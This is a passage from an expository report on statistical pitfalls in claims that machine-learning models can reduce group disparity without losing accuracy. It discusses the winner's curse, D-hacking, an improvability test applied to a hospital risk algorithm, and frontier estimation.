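| Starting disparity | Laufer and colleagues reduced the gaps on Adult but found no reliable change on German Credit, where the gap was tiny. Among the Adult models, random forests had the largest gap but the smallest reduction. | Adult has over 30 times as many people as German Credit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the gap from that of sample size. |
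| Model family | Unstable models gave a search more to choose from: on Adult, the gap fell by 4.5 points for decision trees and by at most 1.0 for random forests. In the data of Hays and colleagues, switching from logistic regression improved both accuracy and disparity on two of three datasets. | The ranking of families changes between studies, and a switch helps most when the existing model is weak. |
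| Data size | In the searches by Gillis and colleagues, 200 audit cases produced a model that failed badly on new people, while about 2,100 produced one that kept most of its reduction. Hays and colleagues expect retrained models to differ less when they have more training data. | Neither study varied the amount of data while keeping the dataset and method the same. |

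## How sampling noise can create an apparent free lunch

With only 200 audit cases, the search for a better linear model on German Credit found one with no recall gap, but it failed on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues gave the more extreme example of a rule that approves every past borrower who repaid and every new applicant. A rule of this kind almost always exists, and it could pass the checks that a court might run. The court can measure accuracy only on the firm's old records, where it knows the outcomes, and it might measure disparity on the people the model has judged since.

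No clear line separates this rule from ordinary models. A nearest-neighbours classifier that copies the most similar past case is also perfectly accurate on its own training data, and so is a large enough neural network. A model's accuracy on the data used to build it therefore doesn't show how accurate it will be for new people. Laufer and colleagues want courts to consider a model's complexity as well. If a firm chose logistic regression because it had little data, and a claimant offers a neural network that beats it on every available record, the court should ask whether the network has just memorised those records.

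### How large the winner's curse can be

Choosing between models causes a milder version of the same problem, even if the developer trained none of them on the evaluation data. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that, for decisions in general, the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

Suppose a lender measures its models on 100 people from each of two groups, and each model approves about half of each group. The gap in selection rates then has a standard error of:

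$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.071$$

The standard error of the measured gap is about 7 percentage points. Suppose the lender trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 20 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the 100 measured gaps will on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or 18 points, below the true gap. The model with that measurement would appear to have a gap of about 2 points, even though its true gap is 20.

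Assuming independent errors is unrealistic, because the lender tests every model on the same people. If the sample includes unusually strong applicants from group B, all the models will show a smaller gap, which gives none of them an advantage. With selection rates near one half, two models that disagree about 5% of people have errors with a correlation of 0.9. Only the part of the error that they don't share affects the ranking, and its standard deviation is 7.1 × √(1 − 0.9), or 2.2 points. The best of 100 models will still look 5.6 points better than the average one, even if they all have the same true gap.

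In practice the models' true gaps differ, so some of the winner's measured advantage is real. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. If the true gaps also follow a normal distribution, the share of the measured gain that should survive in new data is:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2(1-\rho)}$$

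τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps, σ is the standard error of a measured gap, and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. The table uses a τ of 2 points, close to the value Hays and colleagues found for logistic regression on mortgage applications. Each gain compares the best of 100 models with the average.

| People in each group | Correlation of errors | Apparent gain if all true gaps are equal | Measured gain if true gaps vary | Real part of that gain | Share that survives |
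|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 17.7 points | 18.4 points | 1.4 points | 7% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 5.6 points | 7.5 points | 3.3 points | 44% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.8 points | 5.3 points | 4.7 points | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.6 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 99% |

These figures assume that every measurement is equally noisy, that every pair of models has the same correlation, and that the sampling error in a model's measured gap is unrelated to its true gap. They also assume that the gaps stay above zero, since a lender trying to treat the groups equally wouldn't want to reverse the disparity. If a few models have unusually small true gaps, the formula may understate how much of a large measured gain is real.

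In the second row, the lender is right to pick the winner, which should have a gap 3.3 points smaller than average. But the lender would be wrong to announce a 7.5-point reduction, or to give up accuracy that only a reduction that large would justify.

Noise can make a new model appear to have a smaller gap than the existing model and be at least as accurate, even when neither is true. Suppose the lender's existing model is truly one percentage point more accurate than each of 100 new models, and all the models have the same true gap. On 200 test cases, one point of accuracy is two people. If each new model disagrees with the existing one about ten people, roughly a third of the new models will look at least as accurate. Among those, the model with the smallest measured gap will appear to have a gap about four points smaller than the existing model's. Switching to that model would appear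 to reduce disparity without losing accuracy, but it would actually lower accuracy by one point and leave the gap unchanged.

### Gaps that shrink by themselves

Organisations usually start looking for a less disparate model because they have measured a large gap. A large measured gap is more likely than a small one to have been inflated by sampling noise, so it tends to shrink when measured again on a new sample, an effect called regression to the mean.

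Suppose a regulator audits many lenders whose true gaps average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and checks 100 applicants from each group at each lender. One lender has a measured gap of 25 points. By the same formula, with no correlation to allow for, only a third of its 15-point excess over the average is likely to be real, so its expected true gap is 15 points. If the lender does nothing, its measured gap should fall by 10 points in the next audit, with no loss of accuracy. If it retrains its model between the two audits, it may credit the retraining for the fall. With 10,000 applicants from each group, the expected true gap would be 24.7 points, so the measured gap should fall by only 0.3 points.

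The recall gap that Gillis and colleagues measured on German Credit fell by almost half from one set of 200 people to another, though the model was the same. A developer can avoid crediting a new model with such a fall by testing it and the old model on the same new set of people.

Retraining can also remove a gap that was specific to one fitted model. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) points out that the usual tests account for uncertainty in measuring a fixed model's gap, but not for uncertainty from the data used to train it. A very large test set can therefore leave little doubt that this model has a gap without showing that another model trained on similar data would have one.

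Their method instead estimates the gap that would remain if decisions followed the true relationship between features and outcomes. In the simplest version, the gap is the difference between the groups' average probabilities of a positive outcome, given the features. An analyst first trains two models on part of the data, one to predict the outcome and one to predict group membership. On the rest of the data, the analyst averages the predicted outcomes within each group. The analyst then corrects these averages for the outcome model's observed errors, giving more weight to errors on people whose features are typical of the group.

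In simulations, this approach produced fewer false findings of unfairness in the population than tests of a single fitted model did, although small samples still caused problems. It suits an organisation that updates its model often and wants to know whether its data will keep producing a gap. For someone a model has already rejected, the relevant gap is still the gap in that model.

### Why "no significant loss" doesn't mean "no loss"

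When Laufer and colleagues searched among decision trees on the Adult dataset, disparity fell and utility dropped slightly. The drop in utility wasn't statistically significant, but it is still the best estimate of the change. Laufer and colleagues don't present this result as a free lunch, though someone else could.

When a test finds no significant difference in accuracy, the data are consistent with no loss, but they may be equally consistent with a loss that matters. If two models disagree about a share m of people, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy on n test cases is about √(m/n). With disagreement about 5% of people and 200 test cases, this is 1.6 points. If the new model is truly two points less accurate, a conventional test at the 5% level would miss the loss about three-quarters of the time, and the developer could then report "no significant loss of accuracy".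 A smaller test set makes this result more likely.

To support a claim of no loss, the developer has to reverse the burden of proof. It first chooses an equivalence margin δ, the largest loss it would regard as negligible. It then accepts the new model only if the data rule out a larger loss:

$$\text{measured change in accuracy} - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} > -\delta$$

The value 1.645 gives one-sided 95% confidence, which is enough because only a loss of accuracy matters here. With a margin of one point and 200 test cases, the new model passes only if its measured accuracy is at least 1.6 points higher than the old model's. With 20,000 test cases, it can pass even if its measured accuracy is 0.7 points lower.

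By the same calculation, a developer whose models are truly equally accurate needs about 6.2m/δ² test cases for an 80% chance of passing. That is about 3,100 people for a margin of one point and 12,400 for half a point, because halving the margin quadruples the required sample.

The margin depends on what a percentage point of accuracy is worth to the organisation, so it can't be derived statistically. In a US lawsuit, it would also depend on the unsettled question of how much an alternative may cost the firm. The developer should set the margin before seeing the results, because one chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough for the model to pass.

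### Averaging over many models

If one model's gap may be luck, a natural response is to look at many models. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and compared their decisions about each person in a test set. They measured "self-consistency", the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B₁ of the B models decide yes and B₀ decide no, it is:

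$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is about one half when the models are evenly split and 1 when they all agree. For random forests on COMPAS, it was close to one half for nearly a quarter of the people tested, so the decision about each of them depended mostly on which model the developer happened to train.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and made no decision about anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree for the system to decide. In a second version, each of the 101 voters was itself a majority vote of many models. These voters agree with each other more often, so the system leaves fewer cases undecided.

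| Data, groups and measure | Average single model | Vote of single models | Vote of combined models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women, recall gap | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic and other applicants, recall gap | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| COMPAS, white and non-white defendants, gap in false positive rates | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |

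They found nearly equal error rates between groups in all but two of their tasks, one of which was Adult. They conclude that most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, and that the disparities in earlier papers often came from testing only a few models.

In the table, voting narrowed the gap on Adult but widened it slightly on the mortgage data, where the average single model had almost no gap. The average gap was also small on COMPAS, but each group's error rate varied widely between individual models trained on these tasks. A researcher who trains a handful of models may get one with a large gap, apply a fairness method to it and report a reduction that ordinary retraining would also have produced.

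The voting systems also skip the hardest cases. On Adult, the first version had an error rate of about 8%, compared with 17% for single random forests, but the error rate among the people it set aside was close to 40%. The system set aside men more often than women, and someone still has to decide those cases. Averaging also doesn't remove a gap in selection rates that comes from different base rates.

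Still, averaging models can improve accuracy and reduce disparity together, without anyone having to select a model that happened to score well. Some error comes from the particular training sample, and averaging removes part of that error for everyone. A lender that relies on a single unstable model, such as a decision tree, has the most to gain.

### D-hacking

A firm can exploit this instability, deliberately or by accident, by trying different models or tests until one shows little discrimination. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) names this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

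To demonstrate it, they used Fairlearn to train four kinds of model with similar selection rates for men and women. They repeated the experiment with ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. On mortgage applications from Boston, logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 points, about twice that of any other model. On one of the ten divisions, however, its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. On German Credit, its gap averaged 9.2 points but was only 0.8 on its best division. (The four averages on German Credit were within about a point of each other, so their ranking means little.)

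A firm that reported only the result from its best data split would mislead readers, even if it really ran that test. A better approach is to split the data many times and use all the results, which can form the basis of a formal test for joint improvement in fairness and accuracy.

Black, Gillis and Hall also tested models on people from a different place. They trained and tested the four models in Boston's Suffolk County, then applied them in a more rural area nearby. Every gap grew, and the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. When they applied income models from California in Tennessee, the model with the smallest gap in California no longer had the smallest. More data from the original place wouldn't have prevented these changes, because the populations were different.

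Claimants can D-hack too. Laufer and colleagues imagine a firm that chooses arbitrarily between two models that look equally accurate and equally disparate during development. After thousands of decisions, the other model turns out to have a smaller disparity between groups among the people who applied, and a claimant presents it as the alternative the firm should have used. The firm could not have known this when it chose. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the firm's past conduct on the data it had during development. If the aim is to choose the best model from now on, the newer data should count as well, and a court would have to decide which aim matters more.

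An organisation can also get a favourable result by changing the measure. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes organisations that calculate many fairness measures and report only those on which the model does well, or that change which personal attributes they analyse until the model passes. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one and has an even chance of looking better on any given measure. With four independent measures, it has a 94% chance of looking better on at least one. Real measures overlap, which lowers the probability, but an organisation can usually choose from more than four.

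To prevent D-hacking, Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. They also argue that since US courts have long asked claimants to show that a disparity isn't just chance, a firm that says its model is fair should have to show that its result isn't chance either.

### When separate samples don't remove the curse

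Held-out data protect against the winner's curse if they contain the outcomes of the decisions the developer wants to evaluate, but often they don't. A lender that plans to approve people it used to refuse has no record of whether they would have repaid. It may use a model's predictions in place of the missing outcomes, and the winner's curse can then remain even if the lender uses separate data for every step.

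*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) illustrates this with an example about resettling refugees. Suppose that refugees with good English find work more easily in every city, and that almost all past refugees went to city B rather than city A. The records can't show whether good English helps everywhere or only in B. Regularisation, a standard technique for stabilising a model when data are limited, attributes half of the benefit to each explanation. The model therefore predicts that refugees with good English will do better in B and those with poor English will do better in A, although the choice of city makes no difference.

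A second model trained on separate data will divide the credit in the same way, so it will show the same imaginary benefit. Both models can be very accurate on past cases because so few of those cases were in city A. Sample splitting removes errors that differ between samples, but this error is the same in each.

To test the problem at a realistic scale, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to 43 locations, with employment outcomes that no assignment policy could improve on average. Evaluations that relied on predicted outcomes still showed gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had used similar methods to estimate gains of 22% to 75%. One of those research teams has since developed estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their proposals with predicted outcomes.

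A safer method uses only people for whom the new policy would have made the same decision as the old one. Each of them stands in for others, with a weight of one divided by the probability of that past decision. If the probabilities are known and the test data are separate, the estimate is unbiased, though it can be very noisy when there are many options. The method also requires some randomness in the old decisions, so a lender that always refused applicants below a fixed cut-off can't use it to learn about them.

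A free lunch requires that disparity falls and utility doesn't. A lender can measure selection-rate disparity without predicting outcomes, but the claim about utility depends on them. Bastani and colleagues' result, although it isn't about fairness, suggests that this claim could be false even after careful sample splitting.

### How limited training data affects the frontier

Noise in the evaluation data makes models appear to differ when they don't, while noise in the training data creates real differences between them by changing the models themselves. Fallah and colleagues study the effects of training-data noise on linear models that predict a number, and they measure disparity as the difference between two groups' average squared errors.

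They show that as the samples grow, a fitted model's errors approach its target on the frontier at a rate set by the inverse square roots of the two group sizes. If a lender has 10,000 past borrowers from group A and 100 from group B, group B's small sample is the main obstacle. Quadrupling it would roughly halve the limit on the error, while quadrupling A's sample would barely help.

How much data the lender should collect from each group depends on what it already knows. If it knows how applicants' features are distributed in each group and lacks only repayment records, it should collect more records from the group that has more weight in its objective, more variable features or noisier outcomes. If it must also learn about the features, and repayment depends on them very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar amounts of data from each.

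Fallah and colleagues find that the overall objective may hardly change when a fitted model misses its target in a way that helps one group and hurts the other. The best model for a given weighting of the groups minimizes the weighted average of their errors. The average is flat at that minimum, so a small mistake in the model barely affects it. The two groups' own errors aren't flat there, so one rises and the other falls, and the changes nearly cancel in the average. In an extension to logistic regression, they find a component of the error that behaves in exactly this way.

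This helps explain why retraining often changes disparity much more than accuracy. It also means that some differences between retrained models are real opportunities to reduce disparity, if the developer has enough evaluation data to recognise them.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) makes stronger claims about the worst-case effects of limited data. It measures disparity as the ratio of two groups' error rates, so a ratio of 1 means equality. One theorem covers noise-free problems for which a perfectly accurate and fair rule exists. For every learning method, the expected ratio is at least one quarter on some problem of this kind. This doesn't establish that there is a gap, because a ratio of exactly 1 also satisfies the bound, although Than interprets the theorem as proof that limited data makes disparity unavoidable.

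Than also argues that strict limits on the ratio can require exponentially more data. The argument uses a lower bound of (1 − p)c/4 on the worst-case error, where p is one group's share of the population and c is a level below which an error rate counts as negligible. If c shrinks very slowly as the data grow, so does the bound, and a small error requires an enormous sample. However, a model's error doesn't depend on the analyst's choice of c, and the bound also holds when c is 1, which implies that no amount of data can guarantee a small error, with or without a fairness limit.

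The exponential requirement therefore comes from how c shrinks. The bound itself amounts to the familiar result that, without assumptions about the patterns in the data, every learning method will fail on some problem. Than's informal explanation, that small groups are harder to learn about, is sound and agrees with the findings of Fallah and colleagues.

### When noise hides a real improvement

Noise can also make a real free lunch look like a failure. Say the lender with 100 people from each group and errors correlated at 0.9 compares its chosen model with a typical one on a new test set of the same size. The chosen model's true gap is 3.3 points smaller, but the difference between the two measured gaps has a standard error of 7.1 × √(2 × 0.1), or 3.2 points. A test at the 5% level would detect the improvement less than one time in five, and about one time in seven the better model would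 appear to have the larger gap.

A firm could then say that it had searched and found no significantly less discriminatory alternative. Concluding that none exists would be the same mistake as treating "no significant loss" as "no loss", but here it would favour the existing model. The null result on German Credit, where the search hardly beat a random pick, is equally weak evidence that no better model existed.

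Analysts can also miss a disparity by counting the wrong kind of uncertainty. Rudoler and colleagues cite work by Huang and Hooker on audits of insurance pricing, where the algorithm being audited is fixed. Analysts who treat it as though it had come from a random sample overstate the uncertainty and can miss discrimination.

Laufer and colleagues note that, without other information, a model with a smaller measured gap is still more likely than not to have a smaller gap in future. If the two models are equally useful, the lender loses nothing by choosing the one with the smaller measured gap, even when the difference isn't statistically significant. The lender would need about 700 people from each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the 3.3-point improvement.

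## A statistical test for joint improvement, applied to a hospital algorithm

In a disparate impact case, a claimant needs to show that a new model has a smaller gap between groups than the old one and also serves the firm's purpose as well as the old one does. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that covers both requirements at once, and applies it to a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to find patients who need extra care.

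### What the test asks

The test describes an algorithm by three numbers: its accuracy in group A, its accuracy in group B and its disparity. Before starting, the analyst decides how to measure each one, which algorithms are permitted (for example, only those that ignore race) and how large an improvement has to be to count. If 0 stands for the existing algorithm, another algorithm a is an improvement when:

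$$\text{Acc}_A(a) - \text{Acc}_A(0) > \delta_A, \quad \text{Acc}_B(a) - \text{Acc}_B(0) > \delta_B, \quad D(0) - D(a) > \delta_D$$

The null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm meets all three conditions. Setting a group's accuracy margin at zero requires accuracy to improve for that group. Setting it slightly below zero would allow a negligible loss, as the equivalence margin in the previous section does.

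The null can be true even when the gap is large. In the earlier example of a lender whose applicants have evenly spread repayment probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 for everyone produces a 25-point gap in selection rates, but it also gives the highest possible accuracy in each group. Any change that narrows the gap lowers accuracy in at least one group, so the null is true.

Now suppose the same lender is too cautious and uses a threshold of 0.6 for everyone. The gap is still 25 points. If the lender may set a different threshold for each group, it could move A's to 0.55 and B's to 0.45. This would halve the gap and raise accuracy by about 0.9 points in both groups, so the null is false. The test therefore checks whether the existing algorithm falls short of the frontier, and a firm on the frontier can have a gap of any size.

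### How the test works

1. The analyst splits the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Using only the training part, the analyst looks for a permitted algorithm that seems to improve on the existing one. This is the candidate.
3. On the test part, the analyst measures the candidate and the existing algorithm and compares them on all three numbers.
4. The analyst bootstraps the comparisons. This means drawing people from the test part with replacement, many times, and recalculating the three differences each time to see how much they vary by chance. The result is a p-value, which measures how easily chance could have produced the apparent improvement.
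5. The analyst repeats the whole procedure with new random splits, then takes the median of the p-values.
6. The analyst rejects the null only if the median is below half the significance level. For a test at the 5% level, it must be below 0.025.

The second step can use any search method. A poor one may miss an improvement, but it can't create a false one, because the test part isn't used to choose the candidate and the comparison therefore avoids the winner's curse.

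The bootstrap is useful because the three differences are calculated from the same people, so they are correlated. If the test set happens to include many patients from group B whom the candidate classifies well, both B's accuracy and the disparity will look better. Resampling whole people preserves this correlation, whereas using three separate formulas would leave it out.

Joint improvement requires all three gains, so a standard way to combine the three comparisons is to use the largest of their p-values. If they are 0.001 for accuracy in A, 0.03 for accuracy in B and 0.0004 for disparity, the joint p-value is 0.03. No further correction for running three comparisons is necessary. When a candidate isn't a joint improvement, at least one of the three gains is missing, and the test for that gain has at most a 5% chance of passing at the 5% level. The chance that all three tests pass can't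 be higher.

Requiring a candidate to pass all three comparisons makes real improvements harder to confirm. If a candidate has an 80% chance of passing each comparison and the three are independent, it has only a 51% chance of passing them all.

### Why the median has to be below half the significance level

P-values from different splits of one dataset aren't independent, because the splits reuse the same people. Halving the significance level makes the rule work however closely the p-values are related.

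Suppose no improvement exists. Then each split has at most a 2.5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.025, so on average at most 2.5% of the p-values are that low. For the median to be below 0.025, about half of them must be. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the average share of low p-values would exceed half of 5%, which is 2.5%, and this contradicts the starting point. So:

$$\Pr(\text{median} < \alpha/2) \le \frac{\alpha/2}{1/2} = \alpha$$

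By the same argument, twice the median p-value is a valid p-value for the whole procedure. It is usually conservative, because the worst case occurs only when the p-values are low together in a few datasets and almost never low in the rest.

### Why repetition makes a lucky split harder to report

With a single split, an analyst who dislikes the result can draw another and report that one instead, which is the simplest form of D-hacking. A reader can't detect this, because the reported split is an ordinary random split.

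Suppose 30% of random splits of a dataset would give a p-value below 0.025. An analyst who keeps trying has a 97% chance of getting one within ten attempts. If the analyst must instead report the median p-value from 101 splits, at least 51 of them have to be below 0.025. Only about 30 are likely to be, and the chance of getting 51 or more is less than one in 50,000. Drawing another 101 splits barely helps, because the median of so many splits depends almost entirely on the data.

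The same feature protects a firm's opponents, because a firm that wants to show that nobody can improve its algorithm can't search for a split on which the candidate fails.

Repeating the test on different splits doesn't correct for an unrepresentative dataset, because every split has the same faults. It also doesn't stop an analyst from trying several measures of disparity or accuracy and reporting whichever leads to a rejection, so the analyst should still register the measures in advance.

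Each split produces its own candidate, so the analyst may end up with 101 slightly different algorithms and good evidence that an improvement exists, but the procedure as a whole does not certify any one of them. Picking the candidate with the best test results would bring back the winner's curse. An organisation should test its chosen candidate on new data before deploying it.

### The hospital algorithm

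The algorithm that Auerbach and colleagues tested was already well known for racial bias. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system used it to measure how much care the patient needed. But less money is spent on Black patients, partly because of unequal access to care, so a Black patient with a low predicted cost could still be very ill.

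According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme of fixed size, about 2.6 times as many Black patients would receive help.

Auerbach and colleagues used data on 48,784 patients, with 3% of them enrolled in a care programme (about 1,460 places). They treated the commercial score as the existing algorithm and judged it and its possible replacements by patients' health needs.

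The median p-value was 0.0001, far below the 0.025 required to reject the null at the 5% level. Auerbach and colleagues found that disparity could fall by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

The result is stronger than the number of patients alone would suggest. If half of them were in the test part, it would contain only about 730 enrolled patients, roughly 130 of them Black at the 17.7% share that Obermeyer and colleagues reported. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

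This is much better evidence than the retraining experiments that disparity can be reduced without losing accuracy. Those experiments mostly compared average results or tested one candidate model on one held-out sample. This test requires that neither group lose accuracy and allows for sampling error in all three measures, and the finding doesn't depend on a single split of the data.

### Why the lunch was free

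The commercial score left room for improvement because it predicted something other than the outcome used to judge it. Suppose a hospital has four white and four Black patients, and the patients in each group have six, five, four and three chronic illnesses. The hospital spends $2,000 per illness on white patients and $1,200 per illness on Black patients, and its programme has four places.

| | Four costliest patients | Four sickest patients |
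|---|---|---|
| White patients enrolled | those with 6, 5 and 4 illnesses | those with 6 and 5 |
| Black patients enrolled | the one with 6 illnesses | those with 6 and 5 |
| Gap in enrolment rates | 50 points | 0 points |
| Accuracy at identifying patients with five or more illnesses, white and Black | 75%, 75% | 100%, 100% |
| Accuracy at identifying the four costliest patients, white and Black | 100%, 100% | 75%, 75% |

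Ranking by cost gives a place to a white patient with four illnesses, whose care costs $8,000, but not to a Black patient with five, whose care costs $6,000. Swapping these two patients closes the gap. If the programme is for the sickest patients, the swap also corrects one mistake in each group. If it is for the costliest patients, the swap adds one mistake in each group, and the hospital faces a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

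So the algorithm could predict cost well and still be far from the frontier for predicting need. Its developers had no reason to look for the improvement, because the algorithm might already have been as good as it could be by their own measure.

An appendix to the paper supports this. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by cost, they could not reject the null hypothesis that no improvement was possible. (One sentence in the main text states this result backwards.) Together, the two tests suggest that most of the joint improvement in accuracy and fairness came from correcting the target, though the appendix test is weaker evidence because failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true.

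The test can't determine which target the algorithm should predict. A hospital that enrols patients to save money might argue that predicting cost is its legitimate purpose, and by that standard there is no proven alternative to its algorithm. A claimant would reply that the programme exists to help patients with complex health needs. The statistical evidence is overwhelming if the claimant wins that argument, but it doesn't support the claim if the hospital wins.

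For the same reason, the 64% figure shouldn't be applied to other organisations. A lender that wants to avoid defaults and whose model predicts default has no such mismatch to correct, though its model might still be badly fitted or its threshold poorly chosen. But organisations often predict what their records contain, such as spending, arrests or past managers' ratings, instead of what they care about, and those cases are promising places to look for a similar gain.

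### What a failure to reject means

A rejection is evidence that a better algorithm exists, since the analyst has found candidates that do better on new people. As with any test at the 5% level, it can be a false alarm. A failure to reject may mean that no better algorithm exists, that the search didn't find one, or that the search found one but the test part was too small to confirm it.

The test can require a lot of data. Suppose a candidate is truly one percentage point more accurate in each group and disagrees with the existing algorithm about 5% of people. For a single split to have an 80% chance of giving a p-value below 0.025 for just one group's accuracy, the test part needs about 3,900 people from that group. If the group makes up a tenth of the population, the test part needs about 39,000 people in total. The smaller group usually determines how much data is needed, and it is often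 the group the test is meant to protect.

A weak search is harder for outsiders to detect. An analyst might search only logistic regression models when the improvement requires a more flexible model, or might search for the highest overall accuracy when the existing algorithm's weakness is its treatment of group B. The p-values would then be high however much data the analyst had. A firm that wanted high p-values could therefore get them by searching badly, without manipulating any numbers.

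The test therefore suits a claimant, who has to prove that an alternative exists, much better than a firm that has to prove that none does. If the firm had the burden of proof, a court would have to ask how the firm searched and how large an improvement its test could have detected, because failing to reject the null hypothesis would by itself be very weak evidence that no alternative exists.

### Estimating the whole frontier instead

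Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, avoid the search by estimating the frontier from a sample and testing whether the existing algorithm is on it. They build on a theory from *Algorithm Design* by Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026).

In this theory, each algorithm is a point on a chart, with group A's error rate on one axis and group B's on the other. Disparity is the difference between the two rates. A firm that can use either of two algorithms can also choose between them at random for each person. If one algorithm has error rates of 10% in A and 20% in B, and another has rates of 20% and 14%, choosing between them with equal probability gives rates of 15% and 17%. The possible points therefore form a convex shape, one with no dents or holes.

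The three most important points on its edge are those with the lowest error for A, the lowest error for B, and the smallest difference between the two errors. Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other at its own best point. In that case, the frontier is the part of the edge between the two groups' best points, and moving along it always lowers one group's error and raises the other's.

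The inputs are group-skewed if, say, A has the lower error rate even at the point that is best for B. This could happen when the features predict A's outcomes much better than B's. The frontier then continues past B's best point to the fairest point, and along this last stretch both groups' errors rise as the difference between them shrinks, which is called levelling down. Liang and colleagues show that making both groups worse off for the sake of fairness can be justified only when the inputs are group-skewed. With balanced inputs, some equally fair algorithm does better for at least one group.

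To estimate the edge, Liu and Molinari use a support function. For each pair of weights on the two groups' errors, w_A and w_B, they find the lowest weighted error that any algorithm can reach. This value defines a line, and no point in the shape can lie below it. Together, the lines for all pairs of weights enclose the shape exactly.

The calculation needs no search because the best algorithm for given weights can decide about each kind of person separately:

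$$\min_a \left[w_A e_A(a) + w_B e_B(a)\right] = \text{average over } X \text{ of } \min_{d} \left[w_A \theta^A_d(X) + w_B \theta^B_d(X)\right]$$

e_A and e_B are the two groups' error rates, X is a person's features and d is the yes-or-no decision. θ is how much making decision d about people with those features is expected to add to a group's error rate. An analyst estimates θ from the data, picks the decision with the lower weighted sum of θ across the two groups for each person, and averages the results. Tracing the levelling-down stretch requires a negative weight on the better-off group's errors, which treats them as a benefit.

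Liu and Molinari work out how far the estimated frontier is likely to be from the true one. This lets them test whether the existing algorithm is on the frontier, whether leaving a feature out altogether would be best, and how far the algorithm is from the fairest point. The 2025 version of their paper corrects for errors in the machine-learning estimates of θ and applies the method to hospital care management. They too find alternatives that improve both fairness and accuracy.

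| | Improvability test | Frontier estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms it considers | Any class the analyst permits | Every rule that the features allow |
| What it depends on most | A good search for candidates | Good estimates of each decision's expected errors |
| What it gives | Evidence that an improvement exists, with candidates | An estimate of the frontier and of the distance to its fairest point |

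For a claimant with a plausible alternative, the test is simpler than estimating the frontier and requires less of the data. If a bank can only use a short scorecard, the analyst can also restrict the search to short scorecards, whereas the estimated frontier may include rules too complicated for the bank to use.

Frontier estimation is more helpful to a firm defending itself. A precise estimate showing that the firm's algorithm is close to the frontier is positive evidence that little improvement is left, which a failed search can't provide. However, the estimate relies on technical conditions, one of which limits how many people can be near the point of indifference, where the two decisions have almost the same expected error and a small mistake in θ changes the choice. The 2024 version also requires adding a little random noise to features that take only a few values, such as the number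 of dependants.

That version also uses the same measure for accuracy and disparity, so disparity has to be a difference in the errors that define accuracy. It can't combine overall accuracy with a gap in selection rates, as most of the lending examples do. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* removes this restriction by adding a third axis for disparity, and extends the method to data in which some outcomes are missing. It also provides a test of whether caring about fairness adds anything to the frontier beyond the trade-off between the two groups' accuracy. If it does, someone who values fairness enough might choose an algorithm that is less accurate for both groups, which the test by Auerbach and colleagues would never count as an improvement.

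## Field studies of public programmes with limited places

The hospital's care programme had places for only 3% of patients and used a score to help decide who got them. Many public services ration help similarly. A budget pays for k places, a model ranks everyone who might need one, and staff work down the list until the places run out. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested whether four such programmes could equalise recall between groups and still reach as many people in need (*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*).

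The field studies measured utility by precision at k, the share of true positives among the k people selected. With k fixed, precision also determines overall recall and accuracy, since all three depend only on the number of true positives selected. Fixing k also avoids a weakness of the large benchmark comparisons, in which a method could seem to change accuracy or disparity just by selecting more or fewer people.

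### The four programmes

| Programme | Outcome the model predicts | Base rate | Places | Groups compared | Starting recall disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people | 50%, in favour of white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Buildings in areas with median income above and below $55,000 | Between 50% and 250%, in favour of richer areas |
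| School dropout, El Salvador | Student doesn't return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students far above the usual age for their grade, and others | 250% |
| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Projects at poorer and richer schools | Between 50% and 250% |

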